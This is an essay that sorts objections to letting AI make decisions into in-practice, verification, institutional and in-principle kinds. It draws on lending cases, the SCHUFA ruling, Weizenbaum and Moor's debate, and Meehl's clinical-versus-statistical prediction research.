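# In-principle and in-practice objections to letting AI make decisions

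## Two kinds of objection and how to tell them apart

Objections to letting artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions fall into two kinds. An in-practice objection rests on how well a system performs, or on how well people can check its performance, and it weakens as either improves. An in-principle objection would still count against handing over the decision even if the system never erred, everyone knew this, and the law had adapted to it. The dispute predates today's AI, as psychologists were already arguing in 1954 about whether a formula should replace a clinician's judgement. People have since had similar arguments about cars, weapons, medicine, courts and software agents.

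Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan application and nobody at the bank looks at the file. One critic objects that the system often turns away people who would have repaid. Another objects that a human, not a machine, should make the decision. More accurate software would largely satisfy the first critic but would not address the second critic's objection. The same person can hold both views, which makes it hard to tell what would change her mind.

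### Delegation and advice

Delegating a decision to a system means letting its output take effect without a person deciding the case. A system that only advises leaves the decision to a person. Lenders use AI in both ways. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score business borrowers and draft loan memos before a request reaches the bankers. More than 100 banks and credit unions use models from Upstart, an American company that reported in 2025 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated. Banks expect to move from advice to delegation, according to research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft described in Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). SAS and Microsoft sell AI to banks, so they have an interest in that finding.

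The line between advice and a decision is less clear than the definition makes it look. The leading European case began when a lender turned down an applicant in Germany, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay, told OQ that it only passed on information and that its clients made the decisions. This mattered because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's account in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing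 it counts as making the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, identified this step as the doubtful one, since nobody disputed that refusing credit is the type of decision the GDPR covers or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole draw a related distinction between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management, uses this distinction. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions.

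How often people follow a system does not show whether they have delegated to it. A banker who reads every file carefully and one who reads nothing will both agree with an excellent model nearly all the time. They differ only when a file contains something the model missed. The model is advising if the banker would notice it and change the outcome. Otherwise, the bank has delegated the decision to the model, even if a banker signs it.

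### Four questions to ask in order

To find out what kind of objection someone is making, ask these questions of it:

1. Would the objection remain if the system never erred? If not, it is an in-practice objection about errors.
2. Would it remain if people also knew how reliable the system was? If not, it is a verification objection: the system may be reliable, but nobody can yet show that it is. This is still an in-practice objection.
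3. Would it remain if law and procedure had adapted as well? If not, it is an institutional objection, which better performance cannot meet but new liability rules or a right of appeal could. If it does remain, it is an in-principle objection.
4. Does it get stronger as the system improves? Ask this of every objection, whatever the earlier answers. If so, it is an objection that grows with capability.

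"It turns away people who would have repaid" is an objection about errors, and a system that never turned such people away would answer it. But a system that never errs, in the sense relevant here, must pursue the right aim as well as get the facts right. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a delegate as having both beliefs and aims, and one of its examples shows that better information can fail to help when the aims differ. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she always opens it, which brings her 2 on average. Bob knows more, because he has learned one value that the box does not contain. But his payoff from opening it is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box she would want shut and sometimes leaves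 shut a box she would want opened. Across the twelve equally likely cases, Alice gets about 1.92 on average by letting Bob decide, slightly less than by deciding alone.

Someone might still object to a system choosing the aim, even if it chose well. An accurate map does not choose the destination, as *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues, and a city with perfect forecasts still has to choose between traffic flow, pedestrian safety, emissions and housing access. A bank with perfect forecasts of repayment still has to choose how much risk to take on poorer applicants. This objection does not apply if people make that choice and leave only the forecasting and sorting to the system, but more accurate forecasts do not answer it if the system makes the choice.

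Verification is difficult in lending because a bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it turned away would have done so. A system could therefore be flawless without anyone being able to know. Explanations may not help much. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on automated refusals, three researchers in Germany showed that the most popular methods of explaining an AI's output cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. A bank could instead approve a random sample of the applicants its system would refuse and see whether they repay. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a general version of this, in which someone alternates between deciding and delegating and learns from the results. They add that this trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, so verification is hardest for the decisions where people would most want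 it.

The OQ case also contains an institutional objection. On SCHUFA's account of its role, the agency did not have to explain its scores in detail because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not explain them because it generally lacked the information. Even an applicant with an accurate score would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed that gap by reading the law more broadly, which did not require better scoring. Ngugi reports in *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans* that Kenya's central bank has taken a different procedural route, requiring banks to seek approval before they use AI to approve or reject loans.

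The complaint "nobody gave it the power to decide" is usually institutional too. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that American law sharply limits government agencies even where they are more expert than Congress or the courts. Expertise alone doesn't give an agency authority, and it wouldn't give a perfect machine authority either, but a legislature could. The objection is in-principle only if the person making it thinks no legislature could rightly grant that authority.

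The claim that a refusal should come from someone answerable to reasons is an objection that passes all three sorting questions. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness with a courtroom recording. Both may produce the same words, but norms of truthfulness govern only the witness, and the paper holds that AI systems built to optimize are like the recording. Its reply to critics adds that such systems stop resembling real agents in novel contexts and under adversarial pressure. This second argument is about errors, so a system that held up in those conditions would answer it. The first argument would remain, because it claims that it matters whether norms govern the decision-maker even when the output is identical. People who care only about outcomes will reject that claim. The four questions cannot settle the disagreement, because they identify what kind of objection someone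 is making, not whether it is a good one.

Some objections grow stronger as AI becomes more capable, including the objection that people will lose skills. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* warns that people may lose practice in asking what they should pursue if AI systems keep presenting goals that look ready to carry out. Better proposals give people less reason to practise, so this worry would be strongest with a perfect system.

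Complacency can become a bigger problem for years even as a model improves. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. In an invented example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 loans wrong, and alert reviewers catch 90 of the errors, so 10 get through. Its successor gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewers now expect it to be right and catch only 8, so 12 get through. This is still an objection about errors, because a perfect model would leave reviewers nothing to miss.

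Everyday complaints could often be either kind of objection. In November 2026 the American advocacy group Better Markets criticized a federal bank regulator's AI guidance for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). If an applicant wants those reasons in order to find mistakes, she wouldn't need them from a system she knew to be faultless. If she wants them in order to appeal, a legal right to an explanation would help. The EU's top court strengthened that right in February 2025 when it held that a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to SmarterArticles. But if she thinks that a person who denies her credit owes her an account of why, and that a printout is no substitute, neither accuracy nor the stronger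 legal right will satisfy her.

### "In principle" does not mean "absolute"

An in-principle objection always counts against delegation, but other reasons may outweigh it. Philosophers call such a reason pro tanto. For example, a promise to meet a friend is still a reason to go even when someone breaks it to take an injured stranger to hospital. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that their "non-contingent" objection to autonomous weapons applies however well the weapons perform, but that a large enough moral gain could outweigh it.

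Lawyers use "in principle" in another sense. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the SCHUFA case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes this kind of scoring as "prohibited in principle", meaning prohibited unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions that EU or national law authorizes with safeguards, and decisions to which the person explicitly consents. The court supports the rule by citing risks that include discrimination and inaccurate data, so the rule rests at least partly on in-practice objections. The breadth of the exceptions is still in dispute. The European Commission proposed to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it. By May 2026 the Council, which represents the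 member states, had moved that clarification out of the binding text of its draft and kept the prohibition, as Barczentewicz (2026) complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*.

### A model of the trade-off

A little arithmetic shows how an objection can always count and still lose. Let p_H be the probability that a person gets a decision wrong, and p_A the probability that the AI does. Let L be the harm of an error, and let c be a fixed moral cost of delegating, which arises even when the AI gets the answer right. The expected cost of leaving the decision with a person is p_H × L. The expected cost of delegating it is p_A × L + c. Delegation is better only when the cost of delegating is lower, and dividing both sides by L gives the condition

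p_A < p_H − c/L

Suppose people err 5% of the time and an error does 100 units of harm, so a human decision does 5 units of harm on average.

| Moral cost of delegating (c) | Error rate that the AI must beat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | The AI only has to err less often than a person |
| 2 | 3% | An AI that errs 4% of the time is more accurate than a person, yet delegating to it costs 6 |
| 5 | 0% | A perfect AI only ties |
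| 6 | −1% | No level of reliability is enough |

Even the objection in the bottom row is not absolute. If people erred 10% of the time instead of 5%, a human decision would cost 10 units, and an AI with an error rate below 4% would be the better choice even though the moral cost would still be 6. No amount of human error could outweigh an absolute objection, and no finite value of c can represent one.

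The other kinds of objection fit into the same formula. Take c = 2 again, with its threshold of 3%, and suppose the bank thinks it 80% likely that its system errs 1% of the time and 20% likely that it errs 21% of the time. The expected error rate is 5%, so the bank should keep the decision with a person, even though the system is probably excellent. This is a verification objection because evidence that ruled out the bad case would reverse the conclusion without any change to the system. An institutional objection is a part of c that legal reform can remove. When an objection grows with capability, c rises as p_A falls. Improving the system's error rate from 2% to 1% reduces expected harm by one unit, but if the accompanying loss of human skill raises c from 2 to 4, the sum of expected harm and c rises from 4 to 5. The improved system then only ties with the person, whereas the earlier system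 was the better choice.

A fixed moral cost c seems wrong because it matters less as the stakes rise. If an error does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, a c of 5 means the AI has to beat an error rate of 4.5%, barely stricter than the person's 5%. Anyone who minds an automated prison sentence more than an automated parking fine will think that c should rise with the stakes. If c is always 5% of L, the harm an error does, a perfect AI only ties with a person who errs 5% of the time, however much is at stake.

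The model also needs an agreed standard of error. It is easy to check whether a borrower repaid, but experts disagree about whether a bank struck a fair balance between caution and access to credit. This is the difference between clear and fuzzy standards that the philosopher James Moor describes. Without agreement on what counts as a mistake, there is no p_A to compare with p_H.

It also treats c as comparable with harm. Someone who believes she has a right to a human decision may think that no number of avoided mistakes would make up for losing it. She can accept the algebra and still refuse to put a number on c. The values in the table are invented, so even for people who are willing to trade, they illustrate how the considerations combine but don't estimate where the threshold lies for any actual lender.

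Finally, the error rates have to come from the kinds of problems the AI will actually handle. Suppose a system errs on 1% of routine applications and 10% of unusual ones. At a bank branch where one application in ten is unusual, its error rate is 1.9%, below a threshold of 3%. If the bank then puts the same system online, where anyone can apply in a minute and half the applications are unusual, the error rate rises to 5.5% and delegating to the system becomes a mistake.

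Herrmann and colleagues call the range of problems and options open to a decision-maker its reach. An AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may face situations that people would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The right comparison is therefore between how well the person would do on the problems she would face and how well the AI would do on the problems it would face. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, aims and rule for opening boxes. Alice has access to three boxes and averages about 0.67. Bob has access to the same three and two more that always pay, and he averages 1.9. Alice does better by delegating to Bob even though he is no better at deciding. If the two extra boxes had been traps that neither could recognize, delegating would have left her worse off.

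The same paper distinguishes being willing to delegate any problem from being willing to delegate one type of problem. Delegating any problem requires near-perfect agreement in aims and what the paper calls total trust, which means that whenever the person learns that the AI expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must come to expect at least that amount herself. Delegating one type of problem can make sense with much less agreement, if the benefits of the AI's accuracy or reach make up for the disagreement. A bank that has tested a system on small personal loans knows the system's error rate for those loans, but would have to measure it again before using the system for mortgages.

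## Weizenbaum against Moor: what computers should never decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people should keep making some decisions however good a computer's record was. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not act as judges or psychiatrists. The philosopher James Moor replied in 1979 that there is only one kind of decision computers should never make, and that whether they should make others depends on evidence.

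### Weizenbaum's objection

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what the user typed and building replies around them. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA, recounts that he had not expected people to become so emotionally involved with the program. He was even more concerned that psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients, according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025).

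In his book, Weizenbaum saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach, and he accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, some of them "correct". He objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Making computers more accurate would not answer this objection, because it doesn't depend on their making mistakes.

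He thought those bases unacceptable because a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. People know some things because they have human bodies, and other things only because other people have treated them as human beings. Describing this knowledge in symbols loses part of it. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarizes the book as a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan objects that the first premise is hard to apply, since it is sometimes good to treat people as anonymous, as elections do.

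Weizenbaum also objected to what machine therapy would do to patients. The AI researcher John McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while harming the patient in other ways. He said that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that a patient treated by a computer would likewise come to see himself as a mere object, and he could not see how a treatment with that effect could count as a cure.

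This is also an in-principle objection, because on his account the harm comes from having a machine as therapist, however good its advice. Unlike the argument about alien bases, though, it is also a prediction about patients, so evidence could count against it.

### Moor's reply

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, first deals with the claim that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. He distinguishes the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Only one person at a time has the power to make an American president's decisions, though many may have the ability. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide, and Moor warns that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

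Moor's example of a computer's ability to decide is A. L. Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and improved the formula by playing many games, until it beat a champion. Moor counts this as deciding in a broad sense because the program weighs its options, unlike a coin toss, which only picks one. He denies that deciding has to be conscious, since drivers make complicated decisions in traffic while thinking about something else. Weizenbaum could have accepted all of this because, according to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which takes judgement.

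Moor considered it an empirical question how well a computer can make a given kind of decision. In 1979 he thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most intellectual tasks, and he criticized confident forecasts on both sides. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems within the "visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had called further significant progress extremely unlikely.

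The evidence needed to show competence depends on the kind of decision. Under clear standards, every decision is either correct or incorrect. Someone who regularly picks winning horses is good at it, even if she can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions are hard to classify either way. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but one can ask the professor to justify a particular grade. Justifications matter more as standards get fuzzier, because the track record is weaker evidence.

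Moor's main example of a computer working under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, often before anyone had firmly identified the bacteria. MYCIN, which Buchanan helped develop, used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. It could explain to a physician why it requested a piece of information and how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases.

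That figure measures agreement with experts who, as Moor notes, sometimes disagreed among themselves about what was correct, so it is not an accuracy rate. To tell whether MYCIN was worse than a specialist, we would also need to know how often the experts accepted one another's recommendations. The figure is evidence of MYCIN's ability, but MYCIN only gave advice and had no power to decide.

Weizenbaum compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, whose bases for deciding must be inappropriate there. Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be very good at treating infections. Moor also objects that Weizenbaum never makes clear whether "bases" means a computer's internal workings or the justifications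 it could give. Judges and psychiatrists work under fuzzy standards, so Moor would look at the justifications. A computer might conceivably offer outstanding ones, such as detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

Infections are a favourable example for Moor because a person can know which drug kills a bacterium without ever having been ill. Understanding what a humiliation means to a patient may depend more on personal experience. The comparison with a visiting physician is also weaker than it looks, because she has a human body and had a human childhood, which Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack.

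### Three maxims and one limit

Moor thinks that whether a computer should make a decision depends on more than its competence. He considers three maxims about what computers should never decide and finds each plausible but wrong as a general rule.

The first maxim forbids computers from making any decision that humans want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But a computer might be far better than people at certain medical decisions they want to make themselves, and Moor sees a powerful moral argument for letting it decide if that saved many lives. He doesn't specify who wants to make these decisions. A doctor's wish to keep making diagnoses is a weak reason to let patients die, much weaker than a patient's wish to choose her own treatment.

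Another maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. Moor objects that some work, such as some factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.

The last maxim forbids computers from making any decision that humans cannot override. Moor imagines that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, that computers cause far fewer deaths, and that accidents rise sharply whenever people override the computer. It would then be better to make overriding impossible.

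Moor keeps one limit, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which take priority. Among these he lists human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People judge every other decision by these values, and by definition there are no further ones by which to judge them. He concludes that we should not let computers change them, for example by promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. Someone who believes in moral truths independent of what people want could reply that a machine might be better than us at finding them. Moor would have to answer that we want computers to serve our ends, which is a claim about whose ends count and does not depend on how clever the machine is.

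Moor also stresses that computers are not legally or morally responsible for what they decide. An IBM slide from the same year, shown in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), uses a similar premise to argue that a computer must never make a management decision. Moor concludes instead that people have a continuing duty to ask how the computer's competence has been demonstrated and why it should decide in this situation. He worries that economic pressure will stop them from asking.

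### Whether Moor begs the question

Moor recommends letting computers make decisions wherever this better promotes our values and goals. Weizenbaum was attacking this way of thinking, which *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of teaching notes from the University of St Andrews, calls the "imperialism of instrumental reason". So Moor may be assuming what Weizenbaum disputes.

The charge is partly right about the alien bases. Weizenbaum had already granted that a computer might decide correctly, so evidence that it decides well doesn't answer his objection. Others still make the same argument. In an article from Texas A&M University (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson says that AI can produce the same decisions as people, but with a different causal history. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that people know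 torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, and that a computer without feelings could know it only superficially. The essay denies that the problem is that computers make morally worse decisions.

Moor can still ask what difference the missing understanding makes. If it leads to worse rulings, testing should eventually reveal that, and the objection is in-practice. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre makes this kind of objection, arguing that people's mistakes stay within limits while a machine's can be far more dramatic and unpredictable. A good record in unusual cases would answer it. If the missing understanding changes neither the decisions nor the reasons given for them, Weizenbaum needs to explain why it matters. He did little to explain this, and called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Downes, a writer on education,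 quotes him admitting that his judgements about which research to forbid had no moral force except on himself.

I think a defender can do better than that on his behalf.

Even a perfectly worded condolence letter loses most of its point if nobody meant it. A patient may likewise go to a therapist partly so that another person will listen to her, and better replies from a program would not give her that. This defence suits therapy better than a dispute over a parking fine, where most people mainly want the right result.

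Moor's view can accommodate some of Weizenbaum's objections. If being heard by a person is one of our basic values, delegating a decision to a computer can fail to promote it, however accurate the computer is. Moor also says that people must examine the consequences of computer decision making as well as its competence. So if Weizenbaum's fear about patients' self-image is justified, it counts against machine therapy on Moor's own terms.

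Moor's view cannot accommodate a duty owed to each patient separately. Suppose a clinic's psychiatrists can see only 40 of its 100 patients. If a program interviewed all 100 first, the psychiatrists would save enough time to see 70. Someone who wants patients to get as much human attention as possible should welcome the program, but someone who thinks it wrong to put any patient in front of a machine will still object. Moor gives the objector no reason to weigh that wrong against the program's benefits. In all three of his counterexamples, he judges a maxim by whether breaking it would have better consequences, so they will persuade only people who already think consequences determine what is right.

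### Whether values can be kept apart from decisions

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, raises a different challenge to Moor's own limit. She argues that people cannot keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with computer decision making. Lomfeld and Hromada (2025), in *Why Moral and Legal AI Alignment?*, support her argument by observing that even collecting data involves choosing what to measure and what to leave out.

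Checkers is the easy case for Moor because people had fixed the goal of winning, and Samuel's program only adjusted the weights in its formula as a means to that end. Choosing an antibiotic is harder. A drug that kills many kinds of bacteria may be the safest choice for today's patient, but using it widely breeds resistance that harms later patients. Any rule for choosing between drugs therefore weighs today's patients against later ones, even if the people who wrote it didn't think of it that way. A system that learns from past prescriptions instead may pick up a priority that nobody stated.

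The separation is therefore hardest under fuzzy standards, where people disagree about what counts as a good decision partly because they rank values differently. Moor's limit would restrict computers little, as he says, if it only stopped them from openly rewriting our ultimate goals. But he also reserves the priorities among our values for people, and if every trade-off sets a priority, the limit rules out most of the judicial and medical decisions he was willing to consider.

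People could try to avoid this problem by setting the priorities in advance and letting the computer apply them, but they would have to know their priorities before they meet the cases. In 1979 Moor thought that basic values stay fairly constant, but Moor (1985) says that computing makes new values emerge and that comparing policies forces us to discover what we prefer. If people learn what they value partly by making hard decisions, handing those decisions over raises the earlier worry that they will lose practice in asking what to pursue. Weizenbaum voiced a related fear in a 1985 interview quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*. He expected that people would turn social and political problems over to computers and that the most important questions would go unasked.

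Johnson's objection defeats a strict separation, but a weaker form of Moor's limit still holds, which is that people should be able to find out which priorities a system is applying and change them. This is compatible with Moor's example of the cars, because a legislature can change the rules a car follows or take it off the road even if the passenger cannot override it.

### Moor's open questions since 1979

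Moor illustrated the weakness of computers with the pun "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". People see its several meanings at once, but he wrote that computers were not good punsters. Today's language models can explain the pun. Dreyfus was wrong about further progress. Simon and Newell were right about its direction but far too optimistic about the date.

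Many of the questions about clear standards now have answers. Moor had to invent his figures for computer-driven cars, but researchers can now use real crash data. Diagnostic systems have outscored physicians on sets of difficult test cases.

Competence is harder to establish when standards are fuzzy, although AI systems can now write detailed legal reasoning and have begun to draft arbitration awards. Moor's test relies on justifications, and MYCIN's were informative because they cited the rules that produced its advice. A language model can write a persuasive justification that does not describe how it reached its answer. Human experts can do that too, and Moor points out that people often don't know why they decided as they did. A good justification still shows that good reasons exist for a decision, but it is weaker evidence that the next decision will be as sound.

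Weizenbaum's prediction about patients remains open. Front Porch Republic cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which over half of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 31% of those users found them at least as satisfying as talking to people. It also cites a 2022 study in which 55% of the sample preferred AI-based therapy. These figures show that many people like talking to machines, which Weizenbaum had already seen with ELIZA. To test his prediction, researchers would have to compare how patients see themselves after treatment by a program and after treatment by a person.

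## Clinical judgement against statistical formulas

Moor said that only evidence could show how well a machine makes a given kind of decision. Psychologists had been collecting such evidence since the 1920s, using nothing more advanced than addition. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed it in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person thinks over the facts of a case, alone or in a meeting, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into an answer, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Meehl's book started an argument that lasted for decades, during which most of the critics' factual claims about formulas were tested.

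### How a formula predicts

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each of them, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. A prisoner's predicted risk of breaking parole is the rate at which earlier parolees with the same count broke theirs. Suppose 30 out of 100 people with eight favourable facts broke their parole. The next prisoner with eight would then have a predicted risk of 30%. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted parole outcomes. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the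 earliest such comparison they know of.

Measures on different scales have to be converted to a common scale before a formula can add them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compares two applicants to graduate school. One scored 750 on the entrance test and has a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would be meaningless, because the test score would swamp the grades. The formula therefore converts each number into standard deviations above or below the average applicant, then adds the results with equal weights. Suppose test scores have an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 50, and grades have an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A third measure, the selectivity of the applicant's college, has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

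| | Test score | Grade average | College selectivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 750 (+2.0) | 3.3 (−1.0) | 4 (+1.0) | +2.0 |
| Applicant B | 680 (+0.6) | 3.7 (+1.0) | 3 (0.0) | +1.6 |

The formula ranks A slightly ahead. Nobody had to work out how much each measure matters, only that more of it is better.

Dawes tried these three measures on 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. The equal-weight total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave the students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the admissions committee's own ratings was 0.19. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee's figure comes from only 23 students, all of whom it had already admitted, so they differed less from one another than the applicants had. But Dawes reports the same pattern in four other data sets.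 In one of them, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality tests whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic. The average psychologist's judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the later diagnosis, and equal weights gave 0.34.

Robyn Dawes's most famous formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026) advises in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that couples be asked about their happiness before they start counting, because one woman filed for divorce after seeing her totals.

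Dawes explains these results by saying that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, scored several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' scores for the separate features did. People are also inconsistent. A formula fitted to a person's past predictions usually predicts better than that person does, because it applies their habits the same way every time. So the formula still depends on experts to know what to look for, and replaces them only in the last step, where the decision is made.

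### What the comparisons found

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies. He counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie, so the formula did as well or better in all of them. In one of the most lopsided, from 1941, Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' impressions, with weights she had assigned by judgement. Across all 343 patients it was right about 81% of the time, against about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged how the treatment had turned out, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate.

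*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review, and covers 136 studies of everything from medical diagnosis to business failure. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, who reported the results early, counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 that were roughly tied and 8 that favoured the clinicians. They counted a study as favouring one method only if the margin was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The researchers had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd judge that Meehl's conclusion stood up extremely well for half a century.

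Almost half the studies were ties, though, and people disagree about how to count them. Grove and Meehl award ties to the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Grove and Meehl add that the clinicians had more information than the formula in most studies and never had less. But anyone with a moral objection to delegating, however slight, has a reason to award ties to the person. In the model from the first section, if p_A equals p_H, even a tiny c favours the person unless the money saved outweighs it. The strongest evidence against objectors therefore comes from the 64 studies in which the formula clearly won.

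### Objections that evidence could answer

Grove and Meehl list 17 of clinicians' objections and reply to each. Most of the objections fail one of the first two sorting questions, so they are in-practice objections.

One objection was that the studies describe average clinicians and *the results do not apply to me*. It concerns errors and is fair in principle, since an average can hide a brilliant individual, but the data give it little support. Of the 29 psychologists judging neurosis and psychosis, five beat the equal-weight formula and none beat the best one. In a related study, judges learned after each of 861 cases whether they had been right, and still did much worse than a formula with four equally weighted variables. A clinician could show that she is an exception by keeping a record of her predictions, but without one she has no good reason to think so.

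Clinicians also raised a verification objection, that a formula from another hospital may not fit their patients. Grove and Meehl recommend having someone at the new hospital count the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases, and they point out that clinicians rarely check their own judgement this way before relying on it. The count is harder to keep when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A parole board never learns how the prisoners it kept inside would have behaved, just as a lender never learns whether the borrowers it refused would have repaid.

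A third objection was that *clinicians want to change what happens, not merely predict it*. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will help. They are right, but most formulas make a different kind of prediction. A score that puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 60% does not show whether counselling would lower it to 40% or leave it unchanged. This is another objection about errors, and answering it requires formulas built from data on the effects of treatments.

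The best in-practice objection is that a formula can miss a rare but decisive fact. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who learned that the professor had broken his leg and was in a hip cast would ignore the formula. Clinicians argued that their patients often have psychological equivalents of the broken leg.

Grove and Meehl answer that the clinician and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would do better overall. The studies show that clinicians don't do better, and Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' exceptions tend to be wrong. That conclusion is too strong for the studies that ended in a tie, where each side must have been right about equally often when they disagreed. It also doesn't distinguish between different sorts of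 disagreement, as Grove and Meehl go on to admit. Some happen because the clinician has noticed something special, and others only because she weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently.

Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree about 200 patients, and in each case one of them is right. In 20 cases she has spotted a real exception that the formula misses, such as a broken leg, and she is right in 18 of them. In the other 180 she is just being inconsistent, and she is right in 72. Overall, she is right 90 times and the formula 110 times. The best policy is to follow the formula except in those 20 cases, which gets 126 right.

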